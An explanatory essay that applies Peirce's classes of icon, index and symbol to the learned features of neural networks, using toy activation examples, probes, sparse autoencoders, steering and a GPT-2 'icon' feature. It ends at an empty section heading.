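# Peirce's icon, index and symbol applied to the learned features of neural networks

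## Signs and features: what is being compared

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American logician and scientist, sorted signs into icons, indices and symbols according to what connects them to the things they stand for. A portrait is an icon of its sitter because it looks like the sitter. Smoke is an index of fire because fire makes smoke. The word "fire" is a symbol because English speakers have the habit of taking it to mean fire.

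Researchers who study the insides of neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, also make claims about what stands for what. For example, they find a pattern of internal activity that appears when the input text is in French, and they report that the pattern represents French. They call such a pattern a feature, and most of them call their field mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to studies of small networks in the 1980s. It also describes later discoveries of single units in text-processing networks that track quotation marks, brackets and line length. Reports like these usually name the property a feature represents without explaining why the feature counts as representing it. Peirce's three classes give a way to ask whether the connection is one of icon, index or symbol.

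### Peirce and the three-part sign

Peirce earned his living at the U.S. Coast and Geodetic Survey for thirty-two years, until the end of 1891, where he measured the earth's gravity with pendulums, many of his own design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* records a single academic post, teaching logic at Johns Hopkins University from 1879 to 1884. His main interest was logic, and he came to regard logic in the broad sense as another name for the theory of signs. He reworked that theory from 1867 until about 1910 but kept the division into icon, index and symbol throughout.

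Peirce's basic structure has three parts: a sign, the object it stands for, and an interpretant, which is the effect the sign has in being interpreted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains them with a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign and the mole is its object. The molehill signifies a mole because moles make mounds of this type. Its colour, which depends on the soil, and its size, which depends on the animal, matter little. Only some facts about the mole are signified too, since the molehill shows that a mole is present but not whether it is black or albino, male or female. The interpretant is the gardener's understanding, on seeing the mound, that there is a mole about. That understanding is itself a further sign of the mole, and it can lead to another, as when the gardener warns a neighbour.

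Peirce thought that signification has three parts: a sign, such as a molehill; its object, the mole; and an interpretation that connects them. On this view, a molehill that no one ever takes as evidence of anything has a cause but does not yet signify. Anyone who applies the theory to a neural network therefore has to find something that does the interpreting as well as something that does the representing.

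Peirce's three classes sort signs by how they lead an interpreter to think of their object. An icon, such as a painting of a fire, stands for its object through likeness, including likeness of structure. An index, such as smoke from a fire, stands for its object because the object really affects it or is physically connected with it. A symbol stands for its object through a rule or habit of interpretation. One sign can fall into more than one class. In *What Is a Sign?* (1894), Peirce gives the example of a photograph, which resembles its scene because the circumstances of its making physically forced it to match the scene point by point.

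### Activations and directions

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes the numbers through a series of layers. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the usual formula for a layer, σ(W*x* + *b*), where *x* is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and σ is a fixed function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and offsets.

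Suppose the input is (1, 2), the offsets are zero, and the two rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first row gives 1 + 2 = 3 and the second gives 1 − 2 = −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the layer produces (3, 0). That list is the layer's activation for this input, and each position in the list is a neuron. Real layers have thousands of neurons. A language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one such list for every token. Transformers, the standard design for language models, also have attention layers between layers of this type, which mix information from different positions in the text.

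Mathematicians call such a list a vector, and a vector of two numbers is an arrow on a flat sheet. A direction is then an arrow of length one, and the dot product measures how far an activation points along it: multiply the matching entries and add the results. Imagine a layer with two neurons that stores "this text is in French" along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "this text mentions a dog" along (−0.6, 0.8). The two directions are at right angles. A passage that is French to strength 2 and mentions a dog to strength 1 produces the activation

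2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2).

The dot product of the activations with the French direction gives the strength of French, 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2. The dot product with the dog direction gives the strength of dog, 1 × (−0.6) + 2 × 0.8 = 1. Both match the original strengths exactly. Neither neuron alone is enough to measure either feature, because changing the amount of French or dog changes both activations. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Such neurons are one reason the search for features moved from single neurons to directions.

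### More features than neurons

The toy layer had two neurons and two features. Large networks appear to hold far more features than neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the directions that represent features are not quite perpendicular, so more of them fit in the same space.

Levine's illustration puts five features on the flat sheet, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are both on at strength 1, each reads 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is the overlap between them, the cosine of 72 degrees. If only one of the two is on, the other still reads 0.31 instead of 0. Errors of this size do little harm as long as few features are on at once, and most properties of a text are absent most of the time.

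A ReLU can sometimes remove the error altogether. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an example with three features spaced 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, the readings for the other two are −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so all three readings are correct. When all three are on equally, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so that input cannot be distinguished from one where every feature is off. Superposition makes room for more features but lets them interfere with each other, a tradeoff that is worthwhile when interference is rare. The room for extra features is large because, as Levine notes, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

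Small networks built to study superposition do learn it. The evidence for large language models is less direct, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the idea is true of networks or merely useful for studying them.

### Three tools and what each can show

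Training does not produce a list of features along with the weights, so researchers have to look for them.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property of a text from a model's activations. The researcher labels texts for the property, records the activations, and fits the classifier to predict the labels. In Levine's example, the model has processed "The keys on the table", and the probe must classify the subject as plural from the activation at the last token. The simplest probe takes the dot product of the activation with one direction and checks whether the result passes a threshold.

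A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis to test by other means. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which highly accurate probes relied on the format of the task. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a single neuron that stores two features as a difference, the first minus the second. If both features are rare, a readout with a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, because a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. The best linear probe accounts for only half the variation in each, however rare they become. A researcher who relied on that probe might conclude that the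 network had hardly stored them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained without labels. It turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero number. It is trained to rebuild activations accurately while using few directions. Each learned direction is a candidate feature, which a researcher or another AI model names by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

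This shows that a sum of a few such directions comes close to the original activation, but it may not come close enough. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues report, researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The directions can also split up properties unexpectedly. For example, one may respond to words that begin with "e" except for "elephant", because a separate direction responds to that word. Shi and colleagues cite a control experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that the network computes with the labelled direction.

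In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation and observes what the network does next. For example, the researcher can run a model on "the capital of France is", replace one of its activations with the matching one from "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the replaced activation affects which city the model names. Sharkey and colleagues add that the researcher learns nothing from the swap about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. In another form of intervention, called steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activation. In the example of the keys, a direction steers toward the plural if adding it makes "are" more likely relative to "is".

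Interventions provide the causal evidence that probes lack, but they may create activations that no real text would produce, and the network's response may be just as unnatural. They also don't show what normally activates a feature. For this reason, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the question of which input tokens activate a feature from the question of which output tokens the feature makes more likely. It allows that only one of these questions may have a clear answer for a given feature.

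### Three things "represents" can mean

Suppose a researcher reports that some feature represents January. The researcher could mean that the features for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, with January's between December's and February's. The researcher could also mean that text about January activates the feature, or that later layers treat the feature as January, so that when someone adds it to an activation and asks which month comes next, the model answers February. These readings correspond roughly to likeness, real connection and habit of interpretation, and one can be true without the others.

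Researchers have to check the layout by measuring angles or distances among all twelve features, since a single feature has no layout. To check what activates a feature, they need a wide range of texts, including ones about snow or New Year's resolutions that never mention the month. Checking what later layers do with the feature requires an intervention. Each claim can fail in a different way. The ring might be real but have no effect on anything the model does. The "January" feature might actually respond to winter. A feature might make the model more likely to output "February" whenever a researcher adds it, yet activate on something else in ordinary text.

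Philosophers call this the problem of what fixes the content of a representation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The candidates they mention include the state's relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states, and a match in structure between the network's activity and the world. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from statistical presence in the activations up to an account that predicts what the network does in cases the account was not fitted to. Their scale measures how far a claim goes in explaining the network's workings, whereas Peirce's categories classify the kind of relation it asserts between a feature and what it represents. Even excellent evidence that text about January activates a feature is no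 evidence that the months form a ring in the network's activations.

### Codes that neither resemble nor rest on agreement

The toy layer stored French along (0.8, 0.6). That pair of numbers does not resemble French, and the layer could just as well have used (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for dogs. Shi and colleagues illustrate this by rotating two such directions by 45 degrees, which changes what every neuron responds to but loses no information. If the next layer's weights were rotated to match, that layer would read the same strengths as before.

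The code (0.8, 0.6) does not resemble French, just as the word "dog" does not resemble dogs. But English speakers could have settled on another word, and each uses "dog" because the others do. Nobody agreed on the code. It came from training, which adjusted the layer that produces it and the layer that takes it as input together until the network's errors fell. French text activates the feature, which makes it look like an index. That connection explains why the feature activates, but not why the next layer responds to this direction, rather than another, as French.

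Two recent papers apply Peirce's categories to whole AI systems or classifiers, and their conclusions do not carry over to the individual features of a large model. *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) describes generative AI as a move from symbolic to indexical signs, and it explains the link between a word and its object by linguistic agreement. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) calls a very simple network a symbol when its weights fix a logical rule such as AND. If symbols require agreement, a learned code is not a symbol, and it may fit Peirce's scheme only through whatever makes it an index.

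Peirce's 1894 essay defines a symbol broadly, as a conventional sign or "one depending upon habit (acquired or inborn)", and the fixed response of a trained layer looks much like an acquired habit. But the same essay says that a symbol connects with its object only through "the idea of the symbol-using mind", and it is far from obvious that a network layer has ideas or is a mind. A learned code might be a plain case of a sign that depends on habit, or it might fall outside Peirce's classes, depending on how much his notion of habit requires of whatever interprets the sign.

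## Peirce's three classes and the test each one supplies

Whether a learned code counts as a symbol depends on what Peirce meant by the word. He defined icon, index and symbol many times over more than forty years, and his wording changed. The definitions from 1867, 1894 and 1903 cover most of what he said about them. His short entry on the word "sign" adds a way to tell the classes apart, by imagining that the object or the interpretant is missing.

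### Definitions from 1867 to 1903

In *On a New List of Categories* (1867), Peirce wrote that a likeness, which he later called an icon, relates to its object by "a mere community in some quality". An index has "a correspondence in fact" with its object. A symbol rests on "an imputed character", which is a character the sign doesn't have itself. Bellucci (2021), in *Peirce on Symbols*, gives the example of the word "man". The word is not rational and does not have two legs, but English speakers take it to connote those characters, so it applies to whatever has them.

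Peirce derived the three classes by asking what a person can think about while ignoring something else. People can think of space without colour, but not of colour without space. They can consider the blackness of a stove without considering any other black thing, but they cannot consider a person as a murderer without also considering a victim. An imputed character makes no sense without an interpretation that imputes it. So a likeness depends on a quality the sign has by itself, an index also depends on the object, and a symbol depends on an interpretant as well.

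The 1894 essay reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Peirce describes a man daydreaming about the colour red when a steam whistle startles him. The man opens a door to escape and the whistle stops. When he shuts the door it starts again, so he reopens it to see whether the door is responsible. The daydream is a feeling that involves only itself. The shock of the whistle involves two things acting on each other, and the discovery about the door involves a rule that links one event to another. Peirce saw the same progression in signs. An icon happens to resemble its object but "really stands unconnected" with it. An index and its object "make an organic pair", and a mind can notice the connection but does not create it. A symbol is connected with its object only through a mind that uses it.

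Peirce defined the three classes in a 1903 syllabus for his lectures at the Lowell Institute. An icon refers to its object "merely by virtue of characters of its own", which it would have whether or not the object existed. An index refers to its object by "being really affected by that Object". A symbol refers to its object "by virtue of a law, usually an association of general ideas", and the law causes interpreters to take the symbol as referring to that object.

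Peirce says that anything can be an icon of what it resembles, but only in so far as it is also "used as a sign of it". Likeness alone is therefore not enough to make a feature an icon. Twelve feature directions arranged in a ring resemble the cycle of months, but they are an icon of the calendar only if something uses the ring as a sign of it.

Peirce's requirement that an index be "really affected" by its object is stricter than his 1894 wording, "physically connected", and some of his own examples don't meet it. He calls a low barometer with moist air an index of rain, but rain that has not fallen yet cannot have affected the barometer. The state of the atmosphere links the two, since it moves the barometer now and brings the rain later. Peirce calls this a "probable connection". A feature that activates on snow and New Year's resolutions could be connected with January in the same indirect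 way, which would make it an index of January under the looser definition but perhaps not under the stricter one.

Peirce also changed his mind about how much icons and indices matter. In 1867 he thought logic applied directly only to symbols, because nobody can build an argument out of likenesses or indices alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the change to the early 1880s, when Peirce and his student Oscar Mitchell worked out the logic of "all" and "some". That logic needs signs that pick out individuals without describing them, and Peirce classed those signs as indices. By 1894 he held that general words convey no information without an index. He imagines a man on a country road who points out a house and says its owner is the richest man in the area. If the listener walks to a distant village and repeats that "the owner of a house" is the richest man in those parts, nobody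 there learns anything.

### Image, diagram and metaphor

No list of numbers looks like January, so it matters what Peirce counts as a likeness. He divides icons roughly into images, diagrams and metaphors. An image shares simple qualities with its object, as a colour chip shares the colour of the paint. A diagram represents the relations among the parts of its object by similar relations among its own parts. His definition of a metaphor is harder to follow. A metaphor represents the way a sign represents by means of "a parallelism in something else". The 1894 essay contains what seems to be an example, in which Peirce compares the indices people use in reasoning to the hard parts of a body, such as bones and teeth, and the likenesses to its blood, because indices hold thought up against reality while likenesses feed it. The comparison is based on what these things do rather than how they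 look.

Features might qualify as diagrams. "Many diagrams resemble their objects not at all in looks," Peirce writes, and he illustrates the point with a brace that joins the word "Signs" to the words "Icons", "Indices" and "Symbols". The brace is an icon because it shows three classes grouped under one heading, as they really are, and it resembles its object only in that respect.

His more surprising example is algebra. He writes two equations one above the other:

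a₁*x* + b₁*y* = n₁

a₂*x* + b₂*y* = n₂

Peirce calls this array an icon because it "makes quantities look alike which are in analogous relations to the problem". He sees the obvious objection, which is that the letters and signs are all agreed marks, so the whole thing ought to be a complicated conventional sign. His reply is that a person can learn things from an icon beyond what it took to construct it. The equations show what he means. Solving them for *x* gives

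*x* = (n₁b₂ − n₂b₁) / (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

In the array of equations, the a's stand to *x* exactly as the b's stand to *y*, so swapping the a's and b's in the formula for *x* gives the formula for *y*, with no need to solve the equations again. This follows from the layout and the rules for moving the letters around, although nobody wrote it into the equations. Peirce therefore describes algebra as a case where conventional rules aid the likeness.

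The same combination is possible in a network. The direction for each month could be as arbitrary as the letter *x* while the twelve directions together form a diagram of the year. Peirce's reply to the objection also suggests a strict test of such a claim. Suppose a researcher finds the twelve features separately, without using the order of the months, and the angles among them turn out to give the calendar order. The researcher has then learned something from the layout that was not used to find it. If the researcher instead searched for the flat slice of the activations that best displayed the months in order, the resulting ring may show little more than that the search succeeded.

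### Habit is broader than convention

In a 1901 definition, Peirce calls something a symbol if it is a sign merely or mainly because it is used and understood as one, "whether the habit is natural or conventional". He adds that it makes no difference why the sign was first chosen. His 1894 essay had already allowed, less explicitly, for a habit that is "acquired or inborn". Many accounts of Peirce nevertheless describe a symbol as a conventional sign, and Bellucci collects examples from scholars writing between 1939 and 2016. Peirce is partly responsible, since the examples in the 1894 essay are mostly things like passwords, badges and theatre tickets, which work by agreement.

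*The Criterion of Habit in Peirce's Definitions of the Symbol* (Nöth, 2010) argues that habit is Peirce's real criterion for a symbol, and that Peirce kept mentioning convention mainly so that readers used to the older term would understand him. A convention typically begins with a deliberate agreement among members of a community, whereas a habit can develop in one organism or over the history of a species. Nöth reports that Peirce in the 1890s called it an "error" to limit symbols to conventional signs. Nöth concedes that examples of natural symbols are hard to find in Peirce's writings, so he has to infer them. His candidates are animal signals that are neither icons nor indices, including the learned dialects that differ between populations of one species.

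Bellucci holds that the main natural symbols are concepts. The English word "man" and the French word "homme" depend on different conventions, but speakers of both languages share the concept without having had to agree on it. Peirce writes of "natural symbols" in a 1903 manuscript, where he says they are like conventional symbols except that they depend on natural dispositions. Bellucci also finds the broad definition as early as 1865 and criticises Nöth for treating it as a product of Peirce's later thought.

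Not all conventional signs are symbols, either. Bellucci points out that in 1866 Peirce used the phrase "conventional signs" for tallies and proper names, which belong to the class he later called indices. Peirce later treats the word "that" as a kind of index too because, although its use is conventional, it directs attention to a particular thing without describing it. Bellucci concludes that generality defines a symbol, which stands for a kind of thing and applies to whatever belongs to that kind.

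These two readings could classify the same feature differently. Suppose a feature represents one particular person through an arbitrary direction. It could be a symbol if the criterion is habit of interpretation, but if a symbol must stand for a kind, it is not one, or is at best what Peirce calls a "Singular Symbol", a degenerate type whose object is an existing individual. On either reading, a learned code is not ruled out as a symbol just because nobody agreed on it. It would still have to depend on a habit in Peirce's sense, and he was not thinking of trained networks.

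### Removing the object or the interpretant

Peirce gives his most practical definition in the short entry on the word "sign", paragraph 2.304 of his *Collected Papers*. He considers what would happen to "the character which renders it significant", meaning whatever about the sign lets it stand for its object.

An icon would keep the character that makes it a sign even if its object had never existed. Peirce's example is a pencil streak that represents a geometrical line. A geometrical line has no width, so none exists on paper, but the streak is still long, thin and straight. An index would lose that character if its object were removed, but would keep it if there were no interpretant. Peirce's example is a piece of mould with a bullet hole in it. The hole would not exist without the shot, but it stays in the mould even if nobody ever works out what made it. A symbol would lose that character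 if there were no interpretant. An utterance, for example, signifies what it does only because people understand it that way.

Peirce says that nothing is a sign unless it is interpreted as one, but also that a bullet hole keeps the character of a sign when nobody interprets it. These claims may seem to conflict. Ransdell (1966), in *Charles Peirce*, reconciles them by distinguishing actual signs, which are functioning as signs, from potential signs, which have whatever would enable them to do so even if they never do. No sign functions without an interpretant, but the bullet hole could still signify a shot, whereas a sound that nobody understands as a word has nothing left that connects it with an object.

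Peirce's entry doesn't say whether an icon depends on being interpreted or whether a symbol depends on its object, but other passages do. Ransdell quotes one in which Peirce says that an icon would keep its characters even if it were never interpreted. Peirce also discusses the word "phoenix", which works even though there are no phoenixes, because speakers know the descriptions. An icon can therefore lose both its object and its interpretant and still be a sign, while an index can lose only its interpretant and a symbol only its object.

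To apply this to a network, an experimenter needs a way to remove the object and the interpretant. The object is the property the feature supposedly represents, and the simplest way to remove it is to take it out of the input text. The interpretant is an effect, so the experimenter has to remove or alter whatever the effect occurs in. For a feature, that is its reader, which is whatever takes the feature as input and acts on it, such as a later layer.

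| Class | Peirce's test | Experiment | Result that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | Keeps its character if the object never existed | Measure the angles among a set of feature directions with no text running. Compare them with the relations among the objects, then repeat with the labels shuffled | The true labels match much better than shuffled ones |
| Index | Loses its character without the object, keeps it without an interpretant | Remove the property from a text and change as little else as possible. Separately, disable the later layers | The activation disappears with the property but not with the later layers |
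| Symbol | Loses its character without an interpretant | Leave the activation alone and change only the weights that read it | The network treats the same activation as a different property, or as none |

The French feature passes the test for an index in the toy layer that stores French along (0.8, 0.6) and dogs along (−0.6, 0.8). A passage with French at strength 2 and a dog at strength 1 produces the activation (1, 2). Translating the passage into English while keeping the dog changes the activation to (−0.6, 0.8), assuming the layer has no ReLU to remove the negative number. The reading for French falls from 2 to 0, and the reading for dogs stays at 1. Disabling the next layer changes none of these numbers.

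If we restore the original passage and alter the next layer so that it reads French along (−0.6, 0.8) and dogs along (0.8, 0.6), the activation is still (1, 2), but the layer now reads French at strength 1 and dogs at strength 2. The activation alone doesn't determine which reading is right for that layer. The meaning of (0.8, 0.6) in the rest of the network depends on how the next layer responds to it, so the feature also passes the test for a symbol.

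The pair of directions in the toy network also comes close to passing the test for an icon. The directions are at right angles whether or not the network is processing text. A text can be in French without mentioning a dog, and the right angle resembles this independence of the two properties about as much as Peirce's brace resembles its object. The pair falls short because nothing in the network uses the angle as a sign that the properties are independent.

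### What the experiments can miss

A feature can pass each experiment without meeting Peirce's definition. Any set of directions has angles between them, so a researcher who compares enough sets with enough possible objects will find a match by chance. Shuffling the labels helps rule out some of these chance matches, but it does not show that the network uses the match. The researcher has to intervene to show that, for example by moving one month's activation to a different place in the ring and checking whether the model's answers about dates change to match.

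An activation automatically passes the half of the index test that requires a sign to survive without a reader. A network computes its layers in order, so on a fixed text, changing a later layer cannot affect an activation in an earlier one. But during training, errors at the output adjust the weights of every layer, so the French feature might never have formed if the later layers had been missing from the start. The mould with the bullet hole, by contrast, was not shaped to make holes easy to read. A single activation can therefore pass the test while the learned direction behind it fails, depending on whether the experimenter imagines removing the later layers only after training or from the start.

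The test for a symbol has the opposite problem, because changing the reader will disrupt the use of any feature, whatever its class. The experimenter therefore needs to know what remains afterwards. In the toy example, the feature loses its role in the network, but its activation still rises and falls with the amount of French in the text, and a probe could still measure it.

Steering more cleanly separates what activates a feature from how the network interprets it. Adding 2 × (0.8, 0.6) to the activation for the English passage about a dog gives (1, 2), the same activation as the French passage. The next layer will respond as it would to French, although the text contains no French. This is like drilling a hole in the mould. A detective might conclude that someone had fired a gun, but the hole is not an index of a shot. The detective's habit of reading such holes is intact, as is the next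 layer's response to the direction. A successful steering experiment is therefore evidence about how the network interprets a feature, but provides little evidence about what normally activates it.

### Peirce on mixed signs

Peirce would not have been surprised that one feature can pass several tests. He says it would be "difficult if not impossible" to give an example of an absolutely pure index, or to find any sign with no indexical quality at all, although elsewhere his entry on signs begins by saying that a sign is either an icon, an index or a symbol. He is stricter still about icons, and says that only a possibility can be a pure one. Even an idea in someone's mind qualifies only if it is considered as a mere possibility. A painting represents its subject largely by convention, so he calls pictures and other material likenesses "hypoicons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes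 that by 1903 the three-way division had become something of an abstraction, and that any one sign could combine features of all three.

The 1903 definitions overlap. According to Peirce, an index must share some quality with the object that affects it, so every index involves a peculiar kind of icon. A weathercock is an index because the wind pushes it, but it shows the wind's direction by pointing the same way. A symbol likewise involves a peculiar kind of index, because the things it applies to affect it indirectly, through the associations people form. A chapter in *The Signifying Animal*, a book on language and signs, treats every sign that actually occurs as an index of some kind. To recognise the letter A at the start of a sentence as the English article, a reader must first notice its position on the page and its resemblance to other A's, then apply the habit that makes it a word.

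The three classes are better understood as aspects of a sign than as separate categories. Bellucci makes a similar point about the 1903 system, where icon, index and symbol are one of three sets of parameters that Peirce combines to produce ten classes of sign. Anyone who claims that a feature "is an index" therefore needs to specify which connection they mean. The claim leaves open whether the feature is also part of an icon or has a role that depends on habit.

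Sometimes one aspect still matters more than the others. Peirce's best example is a yardstick, which he classes as an index even though its length makes it look like an icon of a yard. People use yardsticks to measure more accurately than they can by eye, and they can trust the result only because someone compared the stick, directly or through other sticks, with the standard bar in London. Without that comparison, nobody would have reason to rely on the stick, even if it were the right length. For a feature that resembles its object and is also activated by it, the equivalent experiment would disturb the resemblance and the causal connection separately, then check which change damages the network's performance.

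## Which part of a network is the sign, and what it is a sign of

Peirce's tests apply to a sign and its object, so anyone who uses them on a neural network must first choose both. The choice affects the result, since a feature's activation can pass the test for an index while the feature's direction fails it.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers often leave open which part of a network is the sign and what it is a sign of, because they use the word "feature" in two ways. Williams and colleagues point out that it sometimes means a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the representing part the vehicle and what it represents the content, which correspond roughly to Peirce's sign and object.

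The two meanings lead to different research questions. Someone studying content might ask whether a language model represents anything about its users, while someone studying vehicles might ask whether it stores the user's age in one neuron or along a direction.

Even a well-chosen vehicle has properties that play no part in representing, like the colour of the molehill. In the toy layer, the activation (1, 2) has a length of about 2.24, and its second entry is larger than its first. Neither property matters if the next layer responds only to the activation's dot products with the French and dog directions.

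### Types and instances

Peirce's distinction between sinsigns and legisigns helps relate a direction to the activations along it. A sinsign is a single thing or event that acts as a sign, and a legisign is a general type that acts as a sign. His example of a legisign is the word "the". English has only one such word, but it usually occurs fifteen to twenty-five times on a page, and Peirce calls each of these instances a replica. Every replica is a sinsign, but some sinsigns are not replicas. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, Gary f. gives the example of a thundercrack, which can signify a storm without being an instance of any general type of sign.

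A direction and its activations fit this pattern fairly well. If a text has three French passages, they might activate the direction (0.8, 0.6) at strengths 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which would be three instances of one type. The direction may still be a legisign even though nobody has agreed to treat it as significant. Peirce describes a legisign as a type that people have agreed to treat as significant, but he says only that people "usually" establish the law behind it. He adds that every conventional sign is a legisign, followed in the printed text by the bracketed note "but not conversely".

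The fit is not exact, because activations vary in strength. A stronger activation along (0.8, 0.6) can indicate more French, whereas printing "the" in larger type does not change its meaning. The types are also less settled than English words. Researchers choose how many directions a sparse autoencoder's dictionary will hold, and a larger dictionary may replace one direction with several narrower ones. One researcher might therefore count three instances of "French" where another counts two of "French recipe" and one of "French news", although the network produced the same activations for both. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct list of directions. They would judge each list by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and control the network.

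Under Peirce's 1903 definition, every symbol is a legisign, a general type that acts through its instances, or replicas. A single activation in a network can therefore be an instance of a symbol but not a symbol itself. An index can be either a type or a single event. Peirce treats both the word "that", which is a type, and the position of a weathercock at noon, which is a single event, as indices.

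There are at least four candidates for the sign when the toy layer processes a French passage about a dog:

- **A token.** The word "chien" is a symbol of dogs because French speakers have the habit of using it that way. Its appearance is also evidence that the passage is in French.
- **One activation.** The activation of strength 2 along (0.8, 0.6) is an index of the French in this passage. It falls to 0 if someone translates the passage into English.
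- **A direction.** The direction (0.8, 0.6) stays the same after the translation, so it is not an index of the French in this passage. It might be an index of the French in the training text, without which it would probably not have formed. It is also a candidate for a symbol, because the next layer responds to it in a regular way.
- **A set of directions.** Only a set has angles among its members that could match relations among objects, so it is the only candidate for a diagram.

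All four verdicts can be correct at once. The claim that "the French feature is an index" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the sign is the direction or an activation along it.

### A feature for "icon"

Choosing the object can be just as difficult. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, has an entry for feature 17604 in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The feature is one of 24,576 directions from a sparse autoencoder that Joseph Bloom trained on the model's residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to. The feature has to do with icons in the everyday sense, such as pictures on a computer screen, but that does not make it an icon in Peirce's sense.

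Two language models have written labels for the feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is "icons or symbols within a text", and GPT-4o mini's is "the word 'icon' in various contexts". Both labels are for the same vehicle, a direction that is active on 0.007% of tokens, or roughly 220 instances in Neuronpedia's sample of about 3.1 million tokens (24,576 passages of 128 tokens each). But they differ on the object, which could be the word "icon", a passage that refers to an icon in any words, or an icon itself.

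The following examples separate the three possibilities:

| Text | Contains the word "icon" | Refers to an icon | The icon exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Click the printer icon", about real software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentence, about invented software | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Click the little picture of a printer", about real software | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The critic was an iconoclast" | Only as part of a word | No | No |

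A feature for the word should activate on the first two examples but not on the third. It might also activate on the fourth, since GPT-2 may split "iconoclast" into pieces that include "icon". A feature for mentions should activate on the first three but not on the fourth. A researcher could add sentences such as "The singer became an icon" to check whether the feature distinguishes between senses of the word.

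GPT-2 takes in only text, so no result could show that the feature responds to the thing independently of the text. If the wording up to and including "icon" is identical in the first two examples, the activation will be identical too, whether or not the icon exists. Any connection between the feature and real icons must depend on what people write about them.

Neuronpedia lists the tokens that the direction would make more likely if it went straight to the model's output, and this list gives some evidence that the direction is a sign of the word "icon". The top three tokens are "ocl", " icon" and " icons", and "ographically" and "ically" are also in the top ten. The fragments can follow "icon", as in "iconoclast", "iconographically" and "iconically", which suggests that the spelling matters. But "nect" and "igl" are on the list too, and neither label explains them. The calculation also skips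 the ten layers after this point in GPT-2 small. Because GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors for input and output tokens, an early feature that only detected the token " icon" would tend to promote that token as well.

The labels for similar features in other layers are just as unsettled. For a feature in layer 1, Neuronpedia has "icons or iconic figures" and "references to icons". One of its labels for a layer 3 feature is about companies or brands that people call icons. The labels could differ because the features do, or just because the labelling models described them differently. Tests like those in the table could show which.

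How Peirce's categories apply to an activation of feature 17604 depends on what we take its object to be. If the object is the word, the activation is an index of it, because the token causes the activation through only two layers of processing. The word is a symbol of icons, so the activation would be an index of a symbol. If the object is a mention of icons, habit plays a larger part. "The little picture of a printer" could activate the feature only because English speakers use those words to refer to icons and training has adjusted the network to that usage.

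### Codes for words and codes for concepts

Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, call neural activity that encodes a word or other sign a "symrep", and activity that encodes the concept that sign refers to a "conrep". Reading the word "peach" produces both, while seeing a peach produces the conrep and may also produce the symrep. Silver and Mitchell use "symbol" for everything Peirce calls a sign, including icons and indices, so a symrep does not have to encode a symbol in Peirce's sense.

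Their evidence that the two codes differ comes mostly from brain scans. In one experiment, people looked at nouns paired with line drawings while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic activity every millisecond. Researchers could decode the word's length from activity 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appeared, but not by 300 milliseconds. From about 200 to 250 milliseconds until at least 500, they could decode whether the word named something graspable. So the brain seems to encode length, a property of the word, and graspability, a property of the thing it names, at different but overlapping times. As with probes on networks, successful decoding does not show that the brain uses the information.

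If feature 17604 encodes the word "icon", it should respond to the word in every sense but not to paraphrases, whereas a feature that encodes a concept should respond to paraphrases but not to the word's other senses. The feature's position near the start of the network makes it more plausible that it encodes the word, but brain timings can't replace testing the feature itself.

The distinction is harder to apply to some vectors. Silver and Mitchell treat word embeddings, the vectors a network learns for individual words, as codes for concepts because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. But Word2Vec, one of their examples, has one vector for "bank", whether the word means a riverbank or a place to keep money. That vector identifies a spelling, as a code for a word would, though its position relative to other vectors reflects meaning.

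### Verdicts on whole systems

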